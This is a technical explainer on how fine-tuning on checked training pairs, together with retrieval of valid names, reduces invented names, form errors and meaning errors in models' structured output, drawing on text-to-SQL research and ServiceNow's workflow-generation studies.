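# Fine-tuning on checked examples to reduce hallucination in structured output: why it works and where it fails

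## What structured output, hallucination and checked training pairs are

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Connecting such a model to other software requires *structured output*, which is text that follows a formal grammar or schema so that a program can read or run it. Common examples are JSON (a notation for nested, named fields), database queries, function calls, machine-readable plans and formal mathematics. A model that writes good prose can still fail at all of these. One remedy is supervised fine-tuning on *checked pairs*, which means further training on example inputs paired with outputs that have passed a stated check. How much this helps depends on the kind of error, the strength of the check and how far a new input is from the training examples.

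### One request, three wrong answers

Suppose an IT help desk keeps its records in a table called `incident`, and a manager types "close all incidents assigned to inactive users". In a simple invented schema, a correct answer could be:

```json
{"action": "update", "table": "incident",
 "where": {"assigned_to.active": false},
 "set": {"state": "closed"}}
```

A *form error* is output that breaks the grammar or the schema. For example, an answer without its last brace doesn't parse, and one that has all its braces but lacks a required field such as `set` breaks the schema.

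Valid JSON can still contain an *invented name*, a well-formed identifier (of a table, function, software package or entity) that does not exist in the target system. For example, `"table": "incident_ticket"` contains an invented name if the system has no such table. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) gives a typical case from SQL, the standard database query language. The orders table in the paper's database has a column called `O_ORDERDATE`, but models tend to write `ORDERDATE`. This is valid SQL syntax, but the database returns an "invalid identifier" error.

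Finally, the model might write `opened_by.active` instead of `assigned_to.active`. Both fields exist, so the program runs without an error and closes every incident that an inactive user *reported*, including some that a technician is working on today. This is a *meaning error*, which is output that is valid and uses real names but does not carry out the request. In practice it is often the most damaging of these mistakes, because no error message appears.

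### Which of these count as hallucination

Papers define hallucination differently, which changes the numbers they report. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, a study of models that call software interfaces (APIs), use the word only for a call to "an entirely imagined tool" and count a wrong call to a real tool as an error. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024), in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, likewise use it for workflow steps or tables that do not exist. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, count an invented library function as a hallucination but treat a syntax error as closer to a grammatical slip. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, classify a fault as an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could repair the code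 without replacing the thing it refers to. Besides invented names, their definition of hallucination includes false claims, such as a comment that promises an impossible algorithm.

Work on text-to-SQL, the translation of questions into database queries, usually defines hallucination more broadly. *Before Generation, Align it!* (2024) introduced a split between schema-based hallucinations (wrong tables, columns or values) and logic-based ones (real columns, wrong query). Moore, Verma and Dutt (2026) adopt this split in *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation*, so they count an unnecessary join between two real tables as a hallucination. The definition in Lee, Song and colleagues' survey, *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (2025), is broader still, including syntax errors, crashes, unmet requirements and even insecure or wasteful code.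 For convenience, *OpenSearch-SQL* (2025) also includes any deviation caused by random sampling or a small change of prompt.

Patil and colleagues asked the early 2023 version of GPT-4 to write calls to Torch Hub, a library of ready-made models, without giving it any documentation. It invented a tool in 36.6% of cases and chose a real but wrong one in 24.7%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 37% if only invented tools count, or about 61% if wrong choices count too. Reporting separate rates for form errors, invented names and meaning errors avoids this ambiguity.

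### Changing the weights or changing the prompt

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during its initial, general training. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) continues that training on a smaller, chosen set of pairs, each made up of a request and its correct output. The training program feeds in a request, compares the model's predictions with the correct output token by token, and adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. The training loss measures how far off the predictions are. After enough pairs, the model tends to produce the same kind of output for requests outside the set.

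Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory and leaves the owner with a full-sized copy for each task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. It freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that a layer which used to compute Wx now computes

Wx + BAx.

Training changes only A and B. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where r, the rank, is very small. A square W of width 12,288, the width of OpenAI's GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while A and B at rank 2 hold 49,152 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Adding BA to W after training gives a model that runs as fast as the original. Using rank 4 on some of GPT-3's matrices shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

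In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* reported that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices. Sets of checked pairs tend to be small. Béchard and Marquez Ayala, for instance, trained on 2,867 workflows, and capacity is unlikely to be the bottleneck for a dataset of that size.

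The main alternatives leave the weights alone and work on the prompt. *Zero-shot prompting* gives the model the request, perhaps with instructions, and no examples. *Few-shot prompting* puts worked examples in front of the request. Mishra and colleagues cite DAIL-SQL, a system that picks stored examples whose questions resemble the new one and that reached 86.6% accuracy with GPT-4 on Spider, a standard text-to-SQL benchmark. *Retrieval* searches an index for relevant names or documents and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can copy a table name it would otherwise have to recall from its weights. (Constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break a given grammar, intervenes later, while the model is writing.)

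The prompt can greatly affect how often a model invents names. Mishra and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, 500 questions about an Oracle database. Without a list of columns, 97.6% of its queries failed to run. Their system cut failures to 2.6% without any training. It added the column names from the database's catalogue to the prompt, checked the model's column references and sent bad ones back for correction.

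Fine-tuning can also be combined with retrieval. In one training pair from Béchard and Marquez Ayala, the request is to log each new issue and copy it to the problem table. Above the request, the prompt lists two retrieved table names, `issue` and `problem`, and three retrieved steps, `log`, `update_record` and `create_record`. The correct output uses `log` and `create_record` and omits `update_record`. Training on thousands of such pairs gives a model practice in choosing from a list as well as in writing JSON.

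### What "checked" can mean

A *verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an output, such as a parser, a compiler or a database engine. Developers use verifiers to filter training pairs and to score a model's own attempts in reinforcement learning. The checks below are listed from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Form error | Invented name | Meaning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| It parses | Caught, if the check covers the schema | Missed, unless the check looks names up | Missed |
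| It runs | Caught | Caught wherever the program uses the name | Missed, unless it causes a crash |
| It returns the expected result | Caught | Caught, if it affects the run | Mostly caught |
| A person or second model confirms the meaning | Left to the earlier checks | Left to the earlier checks | Mostly caught, with some misjudgements |

Labels in the literature do not always match these rows. The validator in *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) does more than parse a call, but does not run it. It checks that each function name is in a catalogue and that the required arguments are present with the right types. This catches invented functions, but the validator would accept a call that sets an alarm for the wrong hour.

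Running the output is a stronger test, though a request like the help-desk one needs a disposable copy of the data. Where running is impractical, developers can use static analysis, which inspects code without executing it but catches only some errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that static analysis tools detected 14% to 85% of invented library features, depending on the model and the test set. From a manual review, they estimated that even an ideal static method would detect only 48.5% to 77%.

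Output that runs may still be wrong. In the Oracle experiment, 97.4% of the 500 final queries ran but only 62.6% returned the right answer, so more than a third ran and returned a wrong answer. A training set that included every query that ran would have included all of these wrong ones.

Comparing results closes most of this gap. Text-to-SQL researchers call the measure *execution accuracy*. A query scores 1 if it returns the same result as a reference query on the same database, and 0 otherwise. Someone has to supply the reference query, and a match can still be luck. *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) points out that two queries with different meanings may return identical results. If the help desk's test data contains one inactive user, who reported the same two incidents they were handling, the filter on `opened_by` passes. Test data in which the two filters return different incidents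 would expose the error.

The last check is whether the output matches the meaning of the request. *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024) generates function-calling pairs, checks their format, runs the calls, and then has a second language model compare each request with the call and its result. Of 40,000 pairs generated by one mid-sized model, 4,311 failed on format and 15,496 failed to run. The second model rejected 6,424 of the remaining 20,193, nearly a third. For the study's strongest generator, that share was 6%, so the need for this last check depends a good deal on which model generates the examples. *GenesisFunc* (2026) uses a similar sequence, applying rules first and then using GPT-4o to judge meaning.

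Model judges make mistakes too. Dasu and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 138 responses to coding requests and found 8 disagreements, although the judge had a note stating the ground truth for each request. People make mistakes about as often. Gu, Sadler and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond I.I.D*, had graduate students write a question for each formal query in a dataset and had another student cross-check it. In a later sample of 100, three questions still did not match their queries, mostly because someone had read a relation backwards. Checked pairs therefore have a lower error rate but still contain some errors, and knowing which check was used gives a rough idea of which errors remain.

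### Three degrees of unseen input

A fine-tuned model is useful only if it also improves on inputs outside the training set, which can be new in different ways. Suppose the help-desk model was trained on many requests about incidents and users. "Shut every ticket that still sits with someone who has left" is a *new request* because it uses new wording about names that appeared in training. If the company then adds a table called `badge_request` and asks about it, the request contains a *new name*. If the company moves the model to a payroll system, which has its own tables and rules, that system is a *new domain*.

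Gu and colleagues drew a related set of distinctions for questions over knowledge bases, which are large collections of linked facts. They compare the schema items a question needs (relations, classes and functions) with those that occur anywhere in training. In *i.i.d.* generalization, training covers every item and the questions come from the same distribution. In *compositional* generalization training covers every item, but no training example combines them in this way. In *zero-shot* generalization at least one item is missing from training. Their first two levels both fall under new requests, the second being the harder kind, and their zero-shot level spans new names and new domains. (Their "zero-shot" has nothing to do with the number of examples in the prompt.)

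The standard way to test a model is to shuffle the dataset and hold out a random part. For structured output, this mostly tests the model on new requests for names it has already seen in training. Suppose each name occurs in ten pairs and a random tenth of all pairs goes into the test set. For any test pair, the chance that the other nine pairs with its name are also in the test set is 0.1 to the ninth power, or one in a billion. Only rare names have a real chance of being new. The test set in *Gorilla* may have this problem, because Patil and colleagues generated about ten instructions for each of 1,645 APIs and then split the instruction–API pairs, so the same API could appear in both the training and test sets.

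Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, measured how much such a test can overstate a system's ability. Their Advising dataset holds 4,570 student questions about university courses, but only 211 distinct queries once course names and similar values are masked, or nearly 22 questions per query. They built a deliberately limited system that could only pick a query template from the training set and fill in its blanks. It scored 80% on the usual split by question. When they re-divided the data so that no query appeared in both training and test, it necessarily scored 0%. The results for a neural network are more informative, because it could in principle compose new queries. Its score fell from 70% to 0% on Advising and from 71% to 20% on GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography. These were small networks of the time, so the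 size of the drop is weak evidence about current models. Redundancy in the data would still inflate any model's score, though, and even the harder split used familiar tables and columns.

Testing the other degrees requires deliberately splitting the training and test data. Spider keeps whole databases out of training. *Knowledge Graph Question Answering Datasets and Their Generalizability* (2022) argues for a separate test set at each of Gu's levels. Béchard and Marquez Ayala's training workflows came mostly from IT departments, so they collected five more test sets from other customers' deployments. The share of workflow steps that had never occurred in training ranged from 7% to 76% across these sets.

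## How training on checked pairs changes the chance of an error

### The loss and one training step

For a request x whose correct output consists of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the training loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the output tokens and p is the probability that the model gives to each correct token after reading the request and the correct tokens before it. A correct token with probability 0.99 adds 0.01 to the loss, while one with probability 0.05 adds 3.0. The sum usually leaves out the tokens of the request, which the model reads but does not have to predict.

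The model computes these probabilities from scores called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to a logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the correct token's logit rises, by more if its probability was low, and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's probability.

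For the table slot in the request to close incidents, we can keep the arithmetic short by assuming that each candidate name is a single token, that only four candidates have non-negligible probability, and that one training step subtracts the gradient directly from the logits.

| Candidate | Status | Before | Gradient | After one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `incident` | correct | 40% | −0.60 | 60.5% |
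| `incident_ticket` | invented | 30% | +0.30 | 18.4% |
| `ticket` | invented | 20% | +0.20 | 13.6% |
| `problem` | real, but wrong here | 10% | +0.10 | 7.5% |

The two invented names now share 32% of the probability, down from 50%. A second step raises `incident` to 72% and a third to 79%, with the gains shrinking as the gradient does. The real table `problem` loses probability by the same rule as the invented names, because the gradient doesn't depend on whether a name exists. Checking the pairs ensures that the one name that gains probability is real and correct.

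Actual training changes the weights, so a step on one pair also shifts the predictions for other inputs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) presents a formula by Ren and Sutherland for this effect. Roughly, the shift depends on how wrong the model was on the training pair and on how similarly the two inputs' logits respond to a change in the weights. The four-candidate example leaves out this effect, but such simplified models are still informative. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), several effects found in a small softmax classifier also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models.

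### Why form is quick to learn and rare names are not

In a set of 1,000 help-desk pairs, every output contains the tokens for `"action":` and `"table":` in much the same place. In each pass over the data, all 1,000 pairs raise the probability of these tokens, in contexts so alike that the changes add up. If a table name occurs in only one pair, only that pair raises its probability. In the other 999 pairs the name is a wrong answer, so each of them lowers its logit slightly.

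A rare name may also start at a very low probability. Suppose the correct name starts at 0.1%, with the rest of the probability spread thinly over many other tokens. With the same step size as before, it reaches only 2% after three steps but 41% after seven. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this pattern, in which the probability of the correct token stays nearly flat for a long time and then jumps. If training stops during the flat phase, the model's output looks as if it had learned nothing about the name.

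Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, measured how quickly models learn form alone. They fine-tuned 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on strings generated from artificial grammars. They then tested whether each model gave unseen valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single edit that broke the grammar. With enough training strings (512, for example), all 18 models ranked the valid string higher more than 99% of the time. This suggests that a few hundred examples can teach even a small model a grammar with a small, fixed vocabulary, although the test does not directly measure how often a model would write valid output.

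However, what the models learned applied mainly to the grammar they were trained on. When Ghosh and colleagues changed its rules one by one after training, the fine-tuned models did well only on the version closest to the original. They also did no better on the altered grammars than the same models with the example strings in the prompt. A model fine-tuned on one company's JSON format may therefore have little advantage on a format with very different rules.

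The average loss can hide this difference between form and names. If the model gives 59 tokens of a 60-token output a probability of 99.9% each and the one name token a probability of 40%, the average loss per token is only 0.016, but a sampled output would be wrong more often than right.

### Recall and copying

A model can fill a name slot by *recall*, taking the name from its weights, or by *copying* the name from the prompt. The training prompts largely determine which method the model uses during training.

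If each prompt lists the valid names, the model can lower the loss on every pair by finding the listed name that fits the request and writing it out. This procedure is the same for common and rare tables, so the training steps reinforce each other, as they do for form. It can also work for a table that did not exist during training.

Without the list, the model can lower the loss only by memorizing which names go with which kinds of request. When it has not memorized a name, it minimizes the loss by giving each plausible candidate a probability that matches how likely that candidate is to be right. It then has to guess, and its guesses tend to look real because they follow the naming style of the training outputs. Training pairs have the same effect when their list lacks the correct name, perhaps because the retrieval step missed it.

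Copying can go wrong too, since the model still has to pick the right item. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where the answer in a nearby example conflicted with the answer that followed from the whole prompt. About a third of the models favoured the nearby answer. Further training on synthetic documents containing a definition followed by a question about it shifted models towards the answer that fitted the whole prompt. This is a reason to train a help-desk model on lists that contain plausible wrong tables as well as the right one.

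Recall has a further limitation, which researchers call the *reversal curse*. A model trained on "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studies a training method that largely avoids this by hiding parts of a fact and having the model fill them in. On facts about fictional celebrities, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 45% of reversed questions correctly, against almost none after ordinary training. Accuracy fell to 0% when training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for, so that the model never had to predict it from the rest of the fact.

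A line of documentation such as "`badge_request` stores requests for door badges" puts the name first, whereas a user describes the need and the model has to supply the name. Training on documentation alone would therefore teach the model to go from name to description, which is the wrong direction. Checked pairs put the request first and the name in the output, but this helps only with the names they include.

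### Controlled comparisons of training and prompting

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) compares fine-tuning with *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from information in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues invented facts that could not have been in any model's training data, then either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on them or put them in its prompt.

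The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was largest on the celebrity facts. For some celebrities, the training data always put the name before the description, while the test gave the description and offered four names. The model was right almost every time with the full dataset in the prompt, but after fine-tuning its accuracy was close to zero, well below the 25% expected from random choice. Whatever the question, the fine-tuned model consistently preferred the wrong names that had been outputs in training. The equivalent error in a structured-output system would be writing a familiar table name when the request is about an unfamiliar table.

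Other tests gave smaller differences. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 animal and object categories, replaced the real words with nonsense ones, and wrote 2,200 short documents about it. In-context learning was better overall at reversing and combining statements, but it helped little with categories for which the documents gave only one fact. Fine-tuning did better than chance on reversals here, possibly because related facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. The advantage of in-context learning also depended on model size. On some tests, including combining statements, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the data in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

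In the experiment closest to structured output, models had to apply a made-up transformation, loosely based on taking a derivative, to mathematical expressions. In-context learning generally did better than fine-tuning when there were few examples, but its performance changed little as the number of examples grew, while fine-tuning kept improving. Both methods handled new combinations of familiar expression types about as well as familiar combinations, which is encouraging for new requests about known names. Lampinen and colleagues describe this experiment as preliminary. They scored the answers by text overlap, so an expression with one wrong symbol could still score well.

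The researchers then combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They had a model read the training data in its prompt and write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat in-context learning. For checked pairs, a comparable step would be to generate more requests for each rare table and check the results.

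Later work suggests that this benefit is limited to the names and facts in the extra examples. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, fine-tuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on two separate sets of invented facts and wrote extra inferences for only the first. On the second set, the extra data produced no measurable gain over plain fine-tuning. The benefit of training the model to reason at length before answering did carry over to the second set, although on strict reversals the model still scored well below one with the facts in its prompt.

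The reasoning model handled reversals indirectly, by recalling celebrities and their descriptions one after another until one matched the question. This can work only if the model can produce the right name as a candidate. It is very unlikely to do that for a table created after training, so the prompt has to supply the name.

Ghosh and colleagues, by contrast, found that fine-tuning usually beat in-context learning on the grammar used in training. The two sets of results are compatible because Ghosh and colleagues tested form, which recurs in every example, while most of Lampinen and colleagues' tests required using a stored fact in a new way. Together, the results favour using fine-tuning to teach the format and how to choose from a list, and using the prompt to provide the list.

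### How errors add up across slots

An output is faulty if any of its slots is wrong. If each output has n name slots and each slot has an error rate of e, independently of the others, the share of faulty outputs is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Four name slots | Calculation | Faulty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Each fails 5% of the time | 1 − 0.95⁴ | 18.5% |
| Each fails 1% of the time | 1 − 0.99⁴ | 3.9% |
| Three fail 1% of the time, and one needs an unseen name and fails 60% of the time | 1 − 0.99³ × 0.40 | about 61% |

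Cutting the error rate per slot from 5% to 1% removes nearly four fifths of the faulty outputs, but a single unseen name cancels the gain. If only one request in ten needs such a name, 9.7% of all outputs are faulty, and more than 60% of those come from that tenth of requests. On a test set without unseen names, the measured rate of faulty outputs would be 3.9%.

Longer outputs need lower error rates per slot to be equally reliable. If an output has 20 slots and each fails independently 1% of the time, about 18% of outputs contain at least one error. The share is lower if errors tend to occur together, for example because one misread phrase affects several slots.

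### What theory predicts about names

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why some kinds of content produce more errors than others. They relate generating an answer to an easier task, which is judging whether a given answer is valid. Their test for this task consists half of valid answers and half of randomly chosen errors. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting an answer if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

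err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ,

where err is the share of errors among the answers that the model generates, err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of cases it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid answers. If the model misjudges 10% of cases and the last two terms are small, at least about 20% of what it generates is wrong.

The term δ measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the answers it accepts and their share of the training distribution. Training on the usual loss tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large gap could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. The proof depends on δ being small. Suppose the model misclassifies many valid answers because they fall below the threshold. If it is calibrated, it still assigns the below-threshold group about the same total probability as the training distribution does. Most of that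 probability goes to errors, because the group contains far more errors than valid answers.

Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after initial training should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The argument uses an estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, in which the share of items that occur once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports simulations in which hallucination rose roughly in line with this share. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration.

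The bound is of little use for a typical set of checked pairs. Its full form subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a set the size of Béchard and Marquez Ayala's 2,867 workflows, this term is about 1.5, so the bound falls below zero and rules nothing out. It becomes informative only above roughly 8,000 examples. Kalai and colleagues intended it for initial training on far larger collections.

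The Good–Turing estimate is more useful at this scale. If each of 1,000 help-desk pairs uses one table and 100 of those tables occur only once, roughly 10% of future requests will need a table that isn't in the training set. This assumes that future requests resemble past ones, which would no longer hold after a new application is installed.

Some identifiers are also more predictable than birthdays. A model that has seen several columns with the prefix `O_` in an orders table can make a good guess at `O_ORDERDATE`, but the numeric identifiers of the knowledge base Wikidata offer almost no such clues. Repetition alone doesn't guarantee accurate recall. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out that models have often invented book and article references, although most publications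 are mentioned in several places. They suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such titles.

The theory's definition of a fact also differs from what a database accepts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala, on which the bound builds, defines a "fact" as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. If the training data is full of references to a table that the company deleted last year, a model that writes the old name makes no error by this definition, but the database will reject the query.

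However, a program can look up a name from structured output in the system's catalogue even when the model cannot judge whether the name exists, a check that isn't available for birthdays.

### Two limits of learning by imitation

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, but in use it continues from its own output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called *exposure bias*, and Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes of hallucination proposed in earlier studies. If the help-desk model mistakenly writes `"table": "user"` for a request about incidents, it must then choose fields for the wrong table, a situation that none of its training pairs contained.

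Such follow-on mistakes do not change the share of faulty outputs, because an output is already faulty after its first error, but they make the output harder to repair. The mismatch can also lead to an error after a harmless variation. For example, JSON is equally valid with the `where` field before `table`, but if every training output had the opposite order, the model's predictions after writing `where` first may be less reliable.

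The second limit concerns requests that have no correct answer. If every checked pair contains a completed query, the tokens that would begin a refusal are always among the wrong answers, so their probability can only fall in contexts like these. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) made a similar criticism of fine-tuning, noting that it typically forces a model to complete every response and gives it no way to express uncertainty. When a user asks for a report on a table that does not exist, the likely result is a well-formed query with an invented name. (Experiments on teaching models new facts, which a later section covers, point to a related risk.)

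Developers can add pairs in which the correct output is a refusal or a question to the user. These should work best when the prompt lists the valid names, because the model can then learn to decline if nothing on the list fits. Without the list, the model would have to recognise gaps in its recall, and a few example refusals may teach it only to decline requests similar to those in the examples.

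The usual scoring also discourages refusals. Under execution accuracy, a refusal and a wrong query both score 0, so a guess can raise the score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a penalty for errors in the instructions. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a refusal 0 and an error −t/(1 − t), then answering has a higher expected score than refusing only when the chance of being right exceeds t. A help desk that wanted 90% confidence before the model closed any incidents would set the penalty at 9 points.

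*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 4,326 factual questions, first normally and then with a safeguard. With the safeguard, it answered each question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% and correct answers from 49% to 42%. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would rank the version without the safeguard higher, even though it makes about three times as many errors.

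## Generating enterprise workflows in JSON

Companies automate much of their routine office work with *workflows*. A trigger, such as a change to a record, starts a series of steps that look up records, update them or send messages. Conditions and loops control the order of the steps. People usually build workflows in a visual editor, but the software stores each one as structured data, so a language model can write one from a plain-language request. ServiceNow, a company that sells such software, has published two studies of fine-tuning for this task. The 2024 study measures how many invented names remain after fine-tuning and how many of those disappear when the prompt lists real ones. The 2025 study compares a small fine-tuned model with much larger prompted ones.

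### Invented names with and without a list

ServiceNow's platform has tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers add their own, so listing them all in the prompt was impractical. Béchard and Marquez Ayala took about 4,000 workflows from the company's internal deployments and had annotators write a request for each. The steps and tables in these workflows were therefore real, and the main remaining risk was that a request would describe its workflow badly.

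The researchers fine-tuned four sizes of StarCoderBase, an open model trained on code, each with and without retrieved step and table names in the prompt. The main test used 157 requests that expert users had typed into a simple interface.

| Parameters | Invented steps, no list | Invented steps, with list | Invented tables, no list | Invented tables, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.7% | 7.2% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
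| 3 billion | 14.0% | 1.7% | 21.4% | 3.0% |
| 7 billion | 13.7% | 1.9% | 20.6% | 4.2% |
| 15.5 billion | 16.0% | 4.0% | 19.4% | 1.6% |

After fine-tuning on 2,867 examples, every model wrote valid JSON that followed the expected schema. But without a list of names, about one in seven of the steps they wrote and one in five of the tables did not exist. Making the model 15 times larger did not help, which suggests that the models lacked information about the names rather than capacity. Only 60 of the test requests needed a table, so a rate of 4.2% amounts to two or three invented names, and the differences between model sizes in the last column mean little.

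The study has no untuned baseline, so it shows how many errors remained after fine-tuning but not how many fine-tuning removed. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary for valid JSON, which developers can get in other ways, as the next section explains.

The list removed invented names much more effectively than it fixed wrong choices. Béchard and Marquez Ayala also measured the overlap between the generated and expected steps, ignoring order, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the list cut invented steps by almost 12 percentage points, but the overlap only rose from 0.669 to 0.672. If correct steps had replaced most of the invented ones, the overlap should have risen much more. The model probably replaced them with real but unsuitable steps or left them out. Exact matches for triggers, however, rose from 55% to 66%, possibly because an exact match often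 requires the right table name.

In one of the study's examples, a request needed the step `send_slack_message`, but the retriever did not return it. The model instead used the common step `send_notification`, which exists but was not what the user expected.

Such gaps in the list were common, because even the best retriever missed about a quarter of the steps and tables it should have found. The retriever is a small neural network that turns requests and names into vectors and picks the names closest to the request. Before fine-tuning, its recall was 42.5% for steps (in its top 15 suggestions) and 17.0% for tables (in its top 10). Training on pairs of requests and matching names raised these figures to 74.3% and 76.6%. An untuned retriever more than 40 times larger reached 56.1% and 48.9%.

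Béchard and Marquez Ayala made sure that the list in each training prompt contained every name the output needed, except the most frequent steps, which they left out on purpose. The model therefore never trained on a list that lacked the right uncommon step. They did not try adding training examples in which the list was incomplete and the correct output was a question to the user.

### Five deployments with unfamiliar names

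The researchers used five customer deployments to test whether the gain carried over to new names. They gave the 7-billion-parameter model each customer's index of steps and tables and did not train it further.

| Deployment | Requests | Steps absent from training | Invented steps | Invented tables | Overlap with expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 49% | 6.3% | 5.1% | 0.619 |
| 2 | 162 | 76% | 2.0% | 15.1% | 0.612 |
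| 3 | 429 | 34% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 0.743 |
| 4 | 42 | 33% | 1.1% | 15.4% | 0.671 |
| 5 | 353 | 7% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 0.770 |
| Weighted average | | | 1.8% | 6.6% | 0.714 |

On average, the model invented 1.8% of steps, about the same as on the expert requests, so it can evidently copy names from a list even when it never saw them in training. The two deployments with the most unfamiliar steps had the lowest overlap with the expected workflows, at about 0.61, and the most familiar one had the highest, at 0.77. This suggests that unfamiliar names caused more meaning errors than inventions, though five deployments are too few to establish a trend and they also differed in other ways.

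The researchers then withheld the lists from the same model. Invented steps barely changed, at 2.0%, but invented tables rose from 6.6% to 42.8%.

Béchard and Marquez Ayala found that without suggestions, the model fell back on steps it had seen in training but made up table names freely. The way they built the training prompts probably explains this. They left the most frequent steps out of the suggestion lists because they expected the model to memorize them, so the model practiced recalling common steps. But whenever the output needed a table, the list included it, so the model could always copy the name. Only 556 of the 2,867 training examples needed a table. Without a list, the model could still recall real steps, many of them common to all deployments, but few table names.

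The stable 2.0% is misleading because the model avoided inventing steps by using familiar ones where the customer wanted others. On the third deployment, it used 269 different step names with the list and only 122 without it. Across all five deployments, removing the list lowered the overlap with the expected steps from 0.714 to 0.629.

The average rate understates how many different step names are invented, because it counts every use of a common step such as `log`, while an invented name may appear only once. When each distinct name is counted once, the rate for the first deployment is much higher, at 40% without the list and 13% with it. These errors matter most to customers who have added many special steps. ServiceNow's product marks generated steps that do not exist so that the user can correct them.

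### Scoring a small fine-tuned model against large prompted ones

*Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?* (Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the comparison that was missing in 2024. An SLM is a small language model. The team fine-tuned Mistral-Nemo-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, on 1,512 workflows from the company's internal deployments and 766 simpler ones they wrote for the purpose. They compared it with the untuned model and with prompted models, all now old, that included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

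Every model used the same two stages. It first wrote an outline of the workflow that named each step and included the part of the request that the step covers. A separate call then filled in each step's inputs, such as a table, a column and a value. Both stages used retrieval, so the prompted models also received lists of real names.

The researchers wrote detailed instructions for the models that had not been trained on workflows. The outline template had 3,948 tokens and the step-input template had 2,225. Both covered the task, guidelines, constraints with examples, and the output format. With the request and the retrieved names added, the prompts averaged about 6,000 and 3,700 tokens, so a four-step workflow could require about 21,000 input tokens. Adding complete stored workflows for similar requests might have helped these models further, as similar examples have helped text-to-SQL systems.

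To score the results, the researchers used *Flow Similarity*, or FlowSim, which treats a workflow as a tree. Steps inside a loop are branches of that loop, and the inputs of a step are branches of the step. An algorithm finds the cheapest series of insertions, deletions and relabellings that turns the generated tree into a reference tree. The total cost is the tree edit distance, TED. Bechard, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StarFlow*, a related ServiceNow project, give the formula

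FlowSim(F, R) = 1 − TED(F, R) / (|F| + |R|),

where F is the generated workflow, R is the reference and |F| and |R| are their numbers of nodes.

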